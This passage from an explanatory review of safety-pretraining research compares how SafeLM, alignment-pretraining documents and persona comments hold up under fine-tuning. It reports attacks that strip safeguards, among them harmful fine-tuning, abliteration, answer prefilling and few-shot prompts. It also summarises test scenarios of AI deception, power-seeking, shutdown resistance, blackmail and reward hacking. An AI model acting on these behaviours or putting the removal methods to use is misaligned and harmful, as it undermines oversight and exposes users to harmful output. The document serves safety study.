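the probability that the warning token $\tau$ would come next. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest values, then keeps the $k$ most probable of the remainder. The cut is relative, so half the candidates survive even if all of them are harmful. SafeBeam can only choose among continuations that the model itself proposes.

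### Safety before and after fine-tuning

A base model continues text instead of answering questions, so Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as unfinished passages. The ordinary base model completed 44 per cent of them harmfully, compared with 11 per cent for the safety-pretrained model. The new pretraining text therefore changed the model's behaviour before any post-training.

All the models then received nearly the same post-training on a mixture of ordinary conversations and safety examples. Those trained with the warning token also saw it in some of the safety examples. Afterwards, all the models had an ASR near zero on four standard sets of harmful requests, so the ordinary model looked about as safe as the others.

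Fine-tuning on GSM8K's school mathematics raised the ordinary model's ASR to 38.8 per cent, while SafeLM with SafeBeam ended at 8.4 per cent. Maini and colleagues write that the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled, which would put its starting point at about 10 per cent, not near zero. From either starting point, it lost much more of its safety than SafeLM did.

They repeated the test on models trained with only some of the ingredients. Each row of the table adds one ingredient to the row above, except the second, which starts again with only the safest text. The last column gives the log-odds of compliance, which make it easier to compare changes at different compliance rates.

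| Pretraining data | ASR after GSM8K | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8% | −0.46 |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | −0.25 |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% | −0.68 |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | −1.09 |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | −1.39 |
| Warning token and SafeBeam added | 8.4% | −2.39 |

By Maini and colleagues' own figures, moral education brought the smallest gain of the three data additions, though they say it brought the largest. It lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 5.1 points, compared with 10.2 for rewritten text and 8.5 for refusals, and the order is the same in log-odds. Adding moral education did bring the ASR to the lowest level reached through data alone.

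It is harder to tell whether the reasons themselves helped. Llama wrote the moral articles from the refusal dialogues, so this step added both more text on the same subjects and a new kind of text. Training a model on moral education without the refusals, or on twice as many refusals without the moral education, would have separated the effects of content and quantity. The result is equally compatible with the predictions that richer content makes safety last longer and that more data does.

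The safer models did about as well as the others on general tests, with average scores across nine tests between 42.7 and 43.5 per cent for all the data mixtures. But all the models were weak. They scored 27 to 29 per cent on MMLU, where guessing scores 25, and solved fewer than 8 per cent of the GSM8K problems before fine-tuning. The effect on helpfulness is disputed. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, whereas Li, Tang and colleagues found SafeLM noticeably less helpful than their own models on ordinary instructions.

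The near-zero scores before fine-tuning can't show whether SafeLM lost its safety more slowly or just reverted to the behaviour of a safer base model, but the base models' scores provide some evidence. The ordinary model scored 44 per cent as a base model, almost nothing after safety tuning, and 38.8 per cent after fine-tuning on GSM8K. SafeLM scored 11 per cent, almost nothing and 8.4 per cent at the same stages. The gap between the two models was 1.85 in log-odds at the base stage and 1.93 after GSM8K.

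One would expect this if fine-tuning had undone most of the safety tuning in both models and returned each to roughly its old level. It would then be evidence that the base model was safer, not that its refusals were harder to remove. But the match is only suggestive, because the base models completed passages while the tuned models answered requests. It also depends on using the figure with SafeBeam, since the best data mixture without it ended at 20.0 per cent, well above 11.

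### The contribution of SafeBeam

Maini and colleagues' main result is the fall from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent, or 30.4 points. The training data account for 18.8 of these points, and the warning token and SafeBeam, which were added last, together account for the other 11.6. Measured in log-odds, the token and SafeBeam contributed slightly more than half of the improvement (1.00, compared with 0.93 from the data).

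That step combines a change to training with a change to decoding. Most of its benefit probably comes from the decoding, because the warning token doesn't stop a model from writing harmful text and mainly gives SafeBeam something to measure. Li, Tang and colleagues also say the tagging is substantially less effective without SafeBeam.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can apply SafeBeam to every answer, but someone who has downloaded the weights can switch to ordinary sampling without any fine-tuning. The relevant figure for an open model is therefore closer to 20 per cent than to 8.4 per cent. That is still about half the rate of the model trained on raw data, and it is a better measure of what pretraining did to the weights. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), a later study of the same interventions, reports the two kinds of decoding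 separately.

### Why safe text alone did worse

Training only on text with a score of 0 raised the attack success rate after fine-tuning on GSM8K from 38.8 to 43.8 per cent. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. The difference is modest for a comparison of two training runs, and its direction is surprising, but separate work on toxic language gives some reason to believe the result.

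Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, start from how a model represents a concept internally. Suppose that each concept $i$ corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, written as a vector $v_i$ of length 1. They define the concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

The value is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all others and 1 if it matches another direction or its opposite. A model has far more concepts than dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. In a toy transformer with 12 features and 4 dimensions, the average value couldn't fall below about 0.43. Features that were rare in the training data had the most overlap, and their overlap dropped sharply as the researchers made them more common.

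If toxic text is rare in pretraining, the model may represent toxicity in a direction that it also uses for unrelated concepts. Suppressing toxicity later would disrupt those concepts or leave some of the toxicity in place.

To test this in a language model, Li, Chen and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B on the same 20 billion or so tokens of clean web text, adding posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, until these made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the data. Simple classifiers applied to the activations detected toxicity slightly but reliably better in the model with 25 per cent 4chan text than in the clean one. They then tried to make the models less toxic. The table compares the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, of continuations by the clean model and the one trained on 10 per cent 4chan text. Steering means shifting a model's activations away from toxicity as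 it generates text.

| Treatment | Clean data | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on toxic data was initially more toxic than the other model, but it was less toxic under every treatment. Strong steering made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering hardly did. With steering, toxic data helped most when it made up around 10 per cent of the training data, though the researchers expect the best share to vary between models.

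These results make Maini and colleagues' explanation plausible but do not confirm it. Supervised fine-tuning, the method closest to SafeLM's safety tuning, showed the smallest benefit, less than two points. Li, Chen and colleagues also did not fine-tune the models further after detoxifying them. They showed that some exposure to toxic text can make a model easier to correct, but not that the correction lasts longer, and an easier correction could also be easier to undo.

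SafeLM also suggests that the exposure can come from rewritten pages rather than raw abuse. These pages cover the same subjects in a careful tone, and adding them reduced the ASR to 33.6 per cent, lower than with raw web data.

### Tests with harmful fine-tuning data

GSM8K is a mild test because nothing in it rewards compliance with a harmful request. In an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues report a harder test of two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, one baseline and one filtered. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers for 1,218 steps (five passes over the data in batches of 16). They then tested the models on 250 new requests, and GPT-4o graded the answers for willingness and usefulness.

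On average, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the baseline, but it was substantially more vulnerable to few-shot prompts, which put a series of harmful requests with compliant answers before the real request. Circuit breaking, a post-training defence, was effective on these models, although fine-tuning soon undid it in the biology experiments.

O'Brien and colleagues don't say which version of SafeLM they tested, and the version matters a great deal. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, list separately released versions, including ones trained on raw data, on only the safest text, and with the full recipe. When they edited the models to suppress refusal, the full-recipe version kept its refusals best. O'Brien and colleagues describe their version as trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful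 text, and don't mention rewriting, refusals or moral education. That description fits the model trained only on text with a score of 0, which did worse than the raw-data model in Maini and colleagues' own test. If O'Brien and colleagues tested that model, its slight resistance to harmful fine-tuning is no evidence against the full recipe.

Li, Tang and colleagues come closer to testing the full recipe. They compared SafeLM with an ordinary model of the same size, which they had pretrained on 100 billion tokens and given standard safety training. Both refused nearly all direct requests. They then fine-tuned each model on harmful requests and answers, mixing in a few dozen examples of its own post-training data as a simple safeguard. Both models' attack success rates rose above 75 per cent. With SafeBeam, SafeLM's rate still exceeded 60 per cent. Since SafeBeam requires a model that has learned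 the warning token, the tested version presumably included that part of the recipe.

The judge in this test counted any sign of willingness as compliance, even if the answer was of little use, which may have inflated the compliance rates. The two models also differed in their post-training data and amount of pretraining, but SafeLM still did poorly despite having six times as much pretraining as the ordinary model.

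SafeLM was also vulnerable when Li, Tang and colleagues supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and let the model continue. This is expected if refusal depends on the first few tokens of the answer. SafeLM was trained on many refusal dialogues early on, but in those dialogues the refusal comes directly after the request. None of them shows a speaker who starts to help and then stops.

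Li, Tang and colleagues designed Safety Reflection Pretraining to fill this gap. They split the pretraining text into stretches of up to about 100 words and inserted a verdict of safe or unsafe after each one, then used the same format in post-training. After harmful fine-tuning, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way had an ASR of 7 per cent. Models that had learned to write verdicts only in post-training stopped writing them sooner, but they had also seen far fewer verdicts.

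The 7 per cent figure applies only when the developer controls the fine-tuning service, adds some safety data to the user's examples, and makes every answer begin with a verdict. An attacker would not take the last two steps, and without them the attack success rate was 79.5 per cent after harmful fine-tuning and 20.75 per cent after fine-tuning on GSM8K. So neither recipe has stopped people who hold the weights from removing most of the safety through harmful fine-tuning, at least in models of this size.

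SafeLM retained more of its safety after fine-tuning on GSM8K than after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The wrapper hypothesis predicts this difference, because a safe core offers little protection once fine-tuning has added a layer of compliance over it.

### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering gave lasting protection against hazardous biology but apparently not against compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers can filter out knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. They suggest that a propensity, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply, needs no precise information and can emerge from ordinary text. On this view, Maini and colleagues and Li, Chen and colleagues are right that exposure to harmful material can make a model safer, but only where propensities are concerned.

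The distinction is easier to test if one writes the chance of a useful harmful answer as a product:

$$P(\text{useful harmful answer}) = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{complies}).$$

Suppose two models each comply with 5 per cent of dangerous requests. When they comply, one answers correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the other, which was trained on filtered data, 10 per cent. They therefore give useful harmful answers to 4 and 0.5 per cent of dangerous requests. If an attacker raises compliance to 90 per cent in both without teaching any facts, those rates become 72 and 9 per cent. A judge that scores only willingness to comply would rate both models as equal failures.

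The experiments broadly agree with the hypothesis. The filtered biology models were still behind after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, whereas the filtered SafeLM model had only a slight advantage after 1,218 steps of training on harmful requests. But the two experiments differ in nearly everything else, including model size, attack data and post-training. They also measure different factors in the product. The biology models had no instruction tuning and were tested with an exam, which measures ability to answer, while the SafeLM tests mostly measure willingness to answer.

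SafeLM also shows that pretraining data can strongly affect a propensity. The hypothesis concerns removing text, and the rise to 43.8 per cent supports it on that point. Adding rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons then brought the rate, measured after fine-tuning on GSM8K, down to 20.0 per cent. Pretraining had changed what the model was inclined to do in a way that harmless fine-tuning didn't erase. The evidence therefore supports the narrow claim that an attacker with harmful examples can replace a propensity with little effort, regardless of when the model learned it. The broader claim that pretraining can't change propensities would be too strong.

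A model can work out a forbidden fact from permitted ones. Li, Tang and colleagues built an artificial world of drugs and effects to study this. In that world, saying that a drug leads to heart failure is an ordinary warning about side effects, but naming the drug to someone who wants to cause heart failure is harmful. The researchers pretrained small models of 135 million parameters on several versions of the data, taught them to refuse the harmful questions, and then fine-tuned them on harmless questions of a similar form.

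A model whose pretraining data left out only the harmful direction still gave the correct harmful answer to 43.2 per cent of the questions after this fine-tuning. It had evidently learned to reverse the permitted statements. The rate was 62 per cent when the data described the harmful use as dangerous instead of leaving it out. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought the rate close to zero, but also lowered accuracy on permitted questions from about 73 to 54 per cent.

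Rewriting did worse than filtering here, whereas Maini and colleagues found the opposite. The two factors in the product can explain why. In the artificial world, an attack succeeds only if the model names the right drug, and a page rewritten to call the drug's misuse dangerous still contains the drug's name. Many of the requests put to SafeLM need little specialised information, so a rewritten page that teaches the model to treat a subject with care can help even if it keeps the facts. Whether a developer should rewrite or delete a harmful page depends on whether the harm comes from the facts or from the model's willingness to use them.

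A more direct test would filter one hazardous subject out of a single model's pretraining data and teach the model refusals in the usual way. The experimenter would then fine-tune it on harmful requests from other subjects and grade its answers on the missing subject separately for willingness and accuracy. If the hypothesis is right, the model should agree to help but get the answers wrong.

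## Shaping how a model expects AI systems to behave

Refusal dialogues teach a model how a decent speaker answers a harmful request. A chat model responds more specifically as an AI assistant, and its training data contains a great deal about how AI systems behave. Novels describe machines that turn on their makers, and research papers describe models that deceive their developers. A base model that has learned from such text how an AI is likely to behave may behave the same way when prompted to act as one. Alignment pretraining relies on the same mechanism but adds text in which AI systems behave well.

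Tice and colleagues tested this on deception, power-seeking, resistance to shutdown and similar behaviour, which they call misaligned. An AI system can behave in these ways even when no user asks for anything harmful, so their experiments don't measure refusal.

### Removing and adding text about AI

The researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion more. The models differed only in their training text about AI. For one model, the researchers removed every document that contained a term such as "large language model" or the name of a fictional machine such as HAL 9000. They also removed documents that mentioned a robot or other intelligent machine together with a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". The filter removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data and 7.9 per cent of the midtraining data.

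Two other models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of their training data. Language models wrote these documents in the style of news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, film summaries and science fiction. In each document, an AI faces a high-stakes choice, and the text explains why it chose one option over the other. The AI chooses well in the documents for one model and badly in those for the other.

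The test consists of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The researchers based their synthetic documents on the 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts. They held back the 1,503 textbook questions to test whether the effect extended to scenarios that weren't in the documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

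| Text about AI in base training | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. Doing both lowered the rate on the article questions only slightly more, to 4 per cent. The fall from 40 to 6 per cent on the textbook questions shows that the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions, although the two sets of questions share an author, a format and a kind of dilemma.

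Tice and colleagues also tried 880 million tokens of classic stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories helped far less than the targeted documents. The researchers think the targeted documents may have helped more mostly because they resemble the test, though many of the stories' tokens also describe plot and scenery.

### The effect after post-training

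All the models then received the same post-training, which followed Olmo 3's recipe without the reinforcement learning. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens, followed by preference training on 270,000 pairs.

To test whether timing matters, Tice and colleagues also trained models on the aligned documents only late in training. For one model, they spread 500 million tokens of these documents through midtraining. For another, they included the same amount in an extra billion tokens of training at the very end. The table shows the rates on the article questions after post-training, with three different system prompts.

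| Aligned documents added | Base model | No system prompt | "AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% | 41% | 34% |
| Throughout base training | 9% | 13% | 12% | 9% |
| In midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 20% | 14% |
| In the last billion tokens only | 1% | 15% | 14% | 9% |

With the most encouraging prompt, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model given aligned documents throughout. The benefit clearly survived post-training, but this post-training was a mild test. With the plain "AI assistant" prompt, the closest to the one used for the base models, post-training lowered the unfiltered model's rate only from 45 to 41 per cent, and its safety examples had little to do with deception or power-seeking. Even so, the gap between the two models shrank from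 2.1 to 1.6 in log-odds.

Tice and colleagues conclude that midtraining alone captures most of the benefit. It captured about four-fifths with the most encouraging prompt, but only about half without a system prompt. Adding the documents at the very end worked better than midtraining alone, and with some prompts it nearly matched adding them throughout.

When the documents came later in training, they changed the base model more, but post-training also undid more of that change. With the plain prompt, post-training raised the log-odds of a misaligned choice by 2.9 in the model that saw the documents last, by 1.4 in the midtraining model, and by 0.3 in the model that saw them throughout. This pattern fits the idea that early learning is harder to overwrite. However, the model that saw the documents throughout training also saw about ten times as many of them, and each condition had only one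 training run.

Documents about misbehaving AI had opposite effects depending on when they appeared in training. With the most encouraging prompt, the post-trained model scored 21 per cent when the documents appeared throughout base training, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model (lower is better). When they appeared only in midtraining, it scored 42 per cent. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to correct later, as Li, Chen and colleagues found with toxic text, but Tice and colleagues don't have a full explanation.

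### Further training and the missing rebound

If models are elastic, further training on harmless data should move each of these back towards its rate before post-training. A model that started with a good rate would then become safer, and one that started with a bad rate would become more dangerous.

Tice and colleagues tried this with 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, and found no such return. The models generally kept the rate they had at the end of post-training, whatever text about AI they had seen in pretraining. In a preliminary run with about 120 million tokens of a slightly different mix, the models had seemed to drift back towards their base rates, but the drift did not appear in the larger run.

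The model trained on misaligned documents is the most informative case, because post-training had lowered its rate from 51 to 27 per cent with the plain prompt, leaving plenty of room for the rate to rise again. The model trained on aligned documents stayed steady, but this is weaker evidence because its rates before and after post-training were only 3 points apart.

The result still doesn't refute elasticity. Ji and colleagues saw their rebound when they trained models on answers that contradicted the earlier safety training, which multiple-choice questions and Python exercises don't do. The multiple-choice questions had also appeared in midtraining and post-training, and the Python exercises came from a data set made for post-training, so the extra training may have partly repeated earlier training. But the result does remove what would have been the best evidence for elasticity in a realistic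 setting. It also provides no evidence that early alignment lasts longer than late alignment, because alignment held steady in all the models.

Fine-tuning on harmful data, by contrast, caused emergent misalignment, in which a model learns one narrow bad habit and then behaves badly in unrelated situations. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned on each data set, and none did consistently better than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model trained on aligned documents recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

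*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model ten times as large. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens). The documents presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as compatible with good character because it helps developers find those flaws. A model that believed this might learn to hack without concluding that it was bad in other ways. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, but unlike those of Tice and colleagues, they came after post-training.

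If post-training merely selects a character, giving the model safer characters to fall back on should have helped in these cases. It didn't, perhaps because harmful fine-tuning directly selects a different character and leaves the model nothing to fall back on.

### A persona from the first token

The documents of Tice and colleagues mostly describe AI systems in the third person. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead added first-person comments from the assistant to the pretraining text. They wrote a constitution listing the principles the assistant should follow, and had a language model write comments on web pages based on those principles. They inserted each comment at a random point in its page, after a special marker that would later also introduce the assistant's answers in chat.

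The comments appear in 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the corpus. Half of these documents, measured in tokens, are ones the SafeLM classifier rated as harmful, and the other half are a random sample of benign pages. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55 per cent of the 500 billion training tokens.

Minder and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on this data. One was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another only in midtraining, and a third at both stages. The midtraining-only model processed the annotated pages again but was trained only on the comments in them, so its training tokens were exactly the same as the first model's. The baselines were an ordinary model and one trained without the harmful pages. Every model was post-trained on the same 300,000 conversations. The model that wrote the comments also wrote the answers in these conversations,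 under the same constitution.

The researchers measured values in two ways. One test offers four answers to a question, only one of which complies with the constitution. The other presents moral dilemmas from an existing benchmark, such as whether to report fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug or hide them so that patients keep access to it. The researchers measured jailbreak resistance with eight sets of attacks. For seven of the sets, they counted an attack as successful if any of five answers was harmful. They scored the eighth, an iterative attack, differently.

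Early comments made a large difference to the value measures. In the dilemmas, the model trained on comments throughout chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining model and 18 points less often than the ordinary one. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the midtraining and baseline models favoured learning and creativity. All the models trained on comments resisted jailbreaks better than the baselines, but the midtraining model was at least as resistant as the one trained on comments throughout.

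The advantage of early comments in the dilemmas was only about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. It was greater in a larger model trained on more data, so small experiments may not detect it. However, the comparison covers only two sizes and doesn't show whether the additional parameters or data caused the increase.

Minder and colleagues also varied the content of the comments at the smaller size. Third-person comments and neutral summaries both left the score on the constitution test close to the ordinary model's. The first-person voice evidently mattered, which is a reason to doubt that all well-meaning text about AI would work.

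### Post-training as the link to the assistant

Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0 to 60 per cent while keeping the number of conversations fixed. The value measures hardly changed, and the models with comments from the start still did better than the others at every share. Including any safety examples sharply reduced the attack success rate, but raising their share above 5 per cent changed it little. Minder and colleagues conclude that pretraining determines the model's values, while safety examples mainly affect its resistance to jailbreaks.

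The first half of that conclusion needs a qualification, because even with no safety examples, the ordinary conversations still contained answers written under the constitution. When the researchers replaced these with the original answers from the source data sets, the special benefit of early comments in the dilemmas disappeared. They call the missing step persona binding, in which post-training connects the assistant to the character already formed in pretraining. In the dilemmas, the model expressed the values it learned in pretraining only after post-training of a matching kind.

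A further experiment shows that some of the content passes directly from pretraining to the assistant. For each of five articles of the constitution, Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited the article, then asked questions that normally prompt a citation. On average, the model with early comments cited the missing article at 21 per cent of its usual rate. The ordinary model never cited it, because it had never encountered the article.

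### Chemistry lessons and replay

To see how long the values last, Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. Both value measures worsened in every model, though the models trained with comments from the start still scored better. Jailbreak resistance fell sharply in all of them. The attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, and early comments gave no clear protection.

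A lasting lead may reflect only a better starting level. The lead would have to grow in log-odds to show that early values are harder to erode, and Minder and colleagues claim only that it persisted. They also changed how they scored these models, supplying the opening words of each answer, because after chemistry training the models could no longer answer reliably with a single letter. This is fair for comparing chemistry-trained models with each other, but it makes the size of the decline uncertain.

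Adding 3,000 safety examples from post-training to the chemistry data, one for every 20 chemistry examples, prevented most of the damage. The attack success rate stayed at about 2 per cent, and the value scores recovered in all the models, including those pretrained without comments. For a developer who controls the fine-tuning, this is far cheaper than a new pretraining run, but someone who wants a model without safeguards would leave the examples out.

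Such a person could also use abliteration, which removes the internal direction that a model's refusals depend on. This destroyed refusals in all the models, and those with comments lost the most. The models with early comments still kept their lead on the value measures, so values and refusals seem to depend on at least partly different things inside the model. Keeping that lead is useful if the worry is an assistant acting badly of its own accord. It offers little protection against a user who wants harmful instructions, because the model will now provide them regardless of what it chooses in a moral dilemma.

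SafeLM resisted jailbreaks best in Minder and colleagues' comparison with their smaller models, but it had the lowest score on the constitution test and refused 33.2 per cent of harmless requests. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, these unnecessary refusals fell to 17.3 per cent, but jailbreaks succeeded more often.

### The case that post-training dominates

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a finished model's alignment. The group wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which an AI system develops goals that its developers never intended, and the essay answers readers who feared that such stories could bring about what they describe. (Tice and colleagues used the scenario as one of the sources for their test questions.)

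Part of the argument rests on how existing assistants behave. Anthropic's Claude was trained on plenty of fiction about evil machines, yet it mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its post-training was meant to produce. When it misbehaves, for example by flattering users, the behavior usually seems to come from what post-training rewarded.

AI Futures Project also expects the balance to shift further, because developers are devoting a growing share of compute to reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and computer tasks. This training could teach a model to value success and treat everything else as an annoying constraint, regardless of how its pretraining data describes AI. The group admits that it knows of no formal argument that a training stage's share of compute determines how much it shapes the model's values.

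In an experiment at Anthropic, Hu (2025) found that training Claude on fake documents describing it as a habitual reward hacker made it reward hack more often. Every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour removed most of this effect, and only training on the format of answers left much of it in place.

The experiments of Tice and colleagues count against the strongest version of this view. After identical post-training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 41 per cent of the time with the plain prompt, compared with 31 per cent for the model pretrained without text about AI. Ordinary web text made that difference, without any synthetic documents, though one more scenario online may still be "a drop in the ocean", as AI Futures Project puts it. However, these models had no reinforcement learning, the stage AI Futures Project considers most important for the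 future.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, covers that stage. The researchers started with a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini reasoning model. They trained one copy on the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues and another on the misaligned ones, using about 340 million tokens for each. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through reasoning post-training, which combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't mask the effect of the documents.

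On the two-option questions, the model trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected, but the differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found. The two models then scored about the same on five of seven sets of chat tests, which covered topics such as deception, blackmail and compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models. On another, which tested concern for human well-being, the model trained on misaligned documents did better. Both models scored at least as well as the one trained on neither kind of document, so reading about alignment at all may have mattered more than how the AI in the documents behaved.

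The researchers also gave the models agentic tests that gave them chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks. Average scores did not differ significantly. Reinforcement learning affected scores more than the documents did on tests far from the documents' subject matter. Scores on all the chat tests except blackmail improved as reinforcement learning continued.

This supports AI Futures Project's view, but only for one type of text added at one point in training. OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may be too few, that text added earlier might have a more lasting effect, and that other kinds of document might work. Anthropic's results are more encouraging. *Teaching Claude why* reports that documents about Claude's constitution, along with fictional stories about admirable AI systems, improved Claude's behaviour on tests that had little in common with them.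 *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) cites the technical account of this work (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that such effects can survive reinforcement learning.

The disagreement may be partly due to what post-training leaves undetermined. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different midtraining documents, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning, and found that they could end up with different values. Baines and colleagues tested the extent of this effect in an invented shipping business where a model assigns crews to voyages. Some models trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others trained on text about dispatchers who always pick the cheapest crew. All of them then trained on 8,192 example decisions in which both principles led to the same choice.

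When the principles later conflicted, the 110-billion-parameter model followed the one it had read about 90 per cent of the time for the charter and 92 per cent for cost. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with decisions that favoured the opposing principle. After this change, the charter model followed the charter 13 per cent of the time, and the cost model chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time.

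Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect, even when its tasks favoured neither principle. In a different model, the charter documents raised the rate of charter choices by 34 points after supervised training on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most of these results come from a single training run, and the task of choosing crews is very different from deciding whether to deceive a developer.

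AI Futures Project therefore seems right about behaviour that post-training addresses, even briefly. Documents in base training can determine what a model does in cases that the later examples don't cover or leave ambiguous. Such cases matter because no developer can demonstrate the right behaviour in every situation. But a model rewarded on coding tasks may learn a preference that the developer never meant to teach, and the shipping experiments suggest that this wouldn't take many examples.

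### Whether answers measure conduct

Nearly all the evidence that early text about AI has a lasting effect comes from multiple-choice questions. Tice and colleagues used two-option questions because their models couldn't handle realistic tasks with tools and long documents. Minder and colleagues compared the probabilities their models gave to each option, because small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

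A low rate of misaligned choices can come from better reading as well as better values. Suppose a model answers a share $g$ of the questions by guessing or by always picking the same position, and chooses the misaligned action at rate $m$ on the rest. The researchers present every question in both orders, so the recorded rate is

$$r = \frac{g}{2} + (1-g)\,m.$$

If $g$ is 0.9 and $m$ is zero, $r$ is 45 per cent, the same as the unfiltered base model's rate. Such a model's choices would depend little on what the options mean, and it would never prefer the misaligned action. Aligned documents could then lower the rate to 9 per cent by teaching the model to tell the options apart.

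The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, so this possibility is real. But guessing can't push the rate above 50 per cent, and misaligned documents late in base training raised it to between 67 and 74 per cent. At least some of the effect must therefore come from a change in what the model chooses when it responds to the content. It is unclear how much of the fall from 45 to 9 per cent has the same cause.

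Tice and colleagues checked their questions in two ways. In the first check, GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the misaligned options are easy to recognise, but it also shows that a model can produce either answer on request. The second check, which is better evidence, looked at models after the fine-tuning on harmful advice. Those that had begun to give alarming answers in open conversation also chose the misaligned action much more often, so answers to the questions do change when behaviour changes a lot, at least when the change is for the worse.

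In OpenAI's experiment, the aligned documents improved the model's answers to these questions but did not reliably improve its conduct in agentic tasks. Similarly, Anthropic found that training on prompts close to a blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail on that test but did not improve the results of a broader assessment. When the training text resembles the test, a good score may show little about how the model behaves elsewhere. This is a bigger problem for the experiments of Tice and colleagues, whose documents were based on the test's scenarios, than for those of Minder and colleagues, who did not target the dilemmas in training.

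The shipping experiment shows most clearly that what a model says can differ from what it does. Baines and colleagues questioned two charter models, one that had seen only ambiguous examples and one that had also seen the 164 conflicting examples. Both could recall the charter's clauses, and they were about equally likely to say that they preferred following rules to making a profit, but one chose the charter's crew 90 per cent of the time and the other 13 per cent. In the reinforcement learning experiment, models that wrote out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew.

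The existing experiments don't show whether values taught from the start of pretraining would change what a capable agent does. OpenAI's model could carry out the tasks needed to test conduct, but it was trained on its documents only after pretraining. Minder and colleagues introduced their persona from the first token, but their models were too small for agentic tests.

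## Separating timing, amount and constraint

Safety pretraining usually changes timing, amount and constraint together, but a few experiments come close to varying one at a time.

### Early and late versions of the same signal

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, gave models feedback throughout pretraining by conditioning on scores for how well the text matched people's preferences. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, models of around 100 million parameters became less toxic this way than models that were only fine-tuned. That result doesn't show how much further training the difference would withstand. Feedback throughout pretraining also covers much more text than feedback at the end.

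Maini and colleagues compared models after further training. The attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning on GSM8K was about 8 per cent when SafeLM's warning token appeared in unsafe text from pretraining onwards, compared with about 30 per cent when the token appeared only in instruction tuning.

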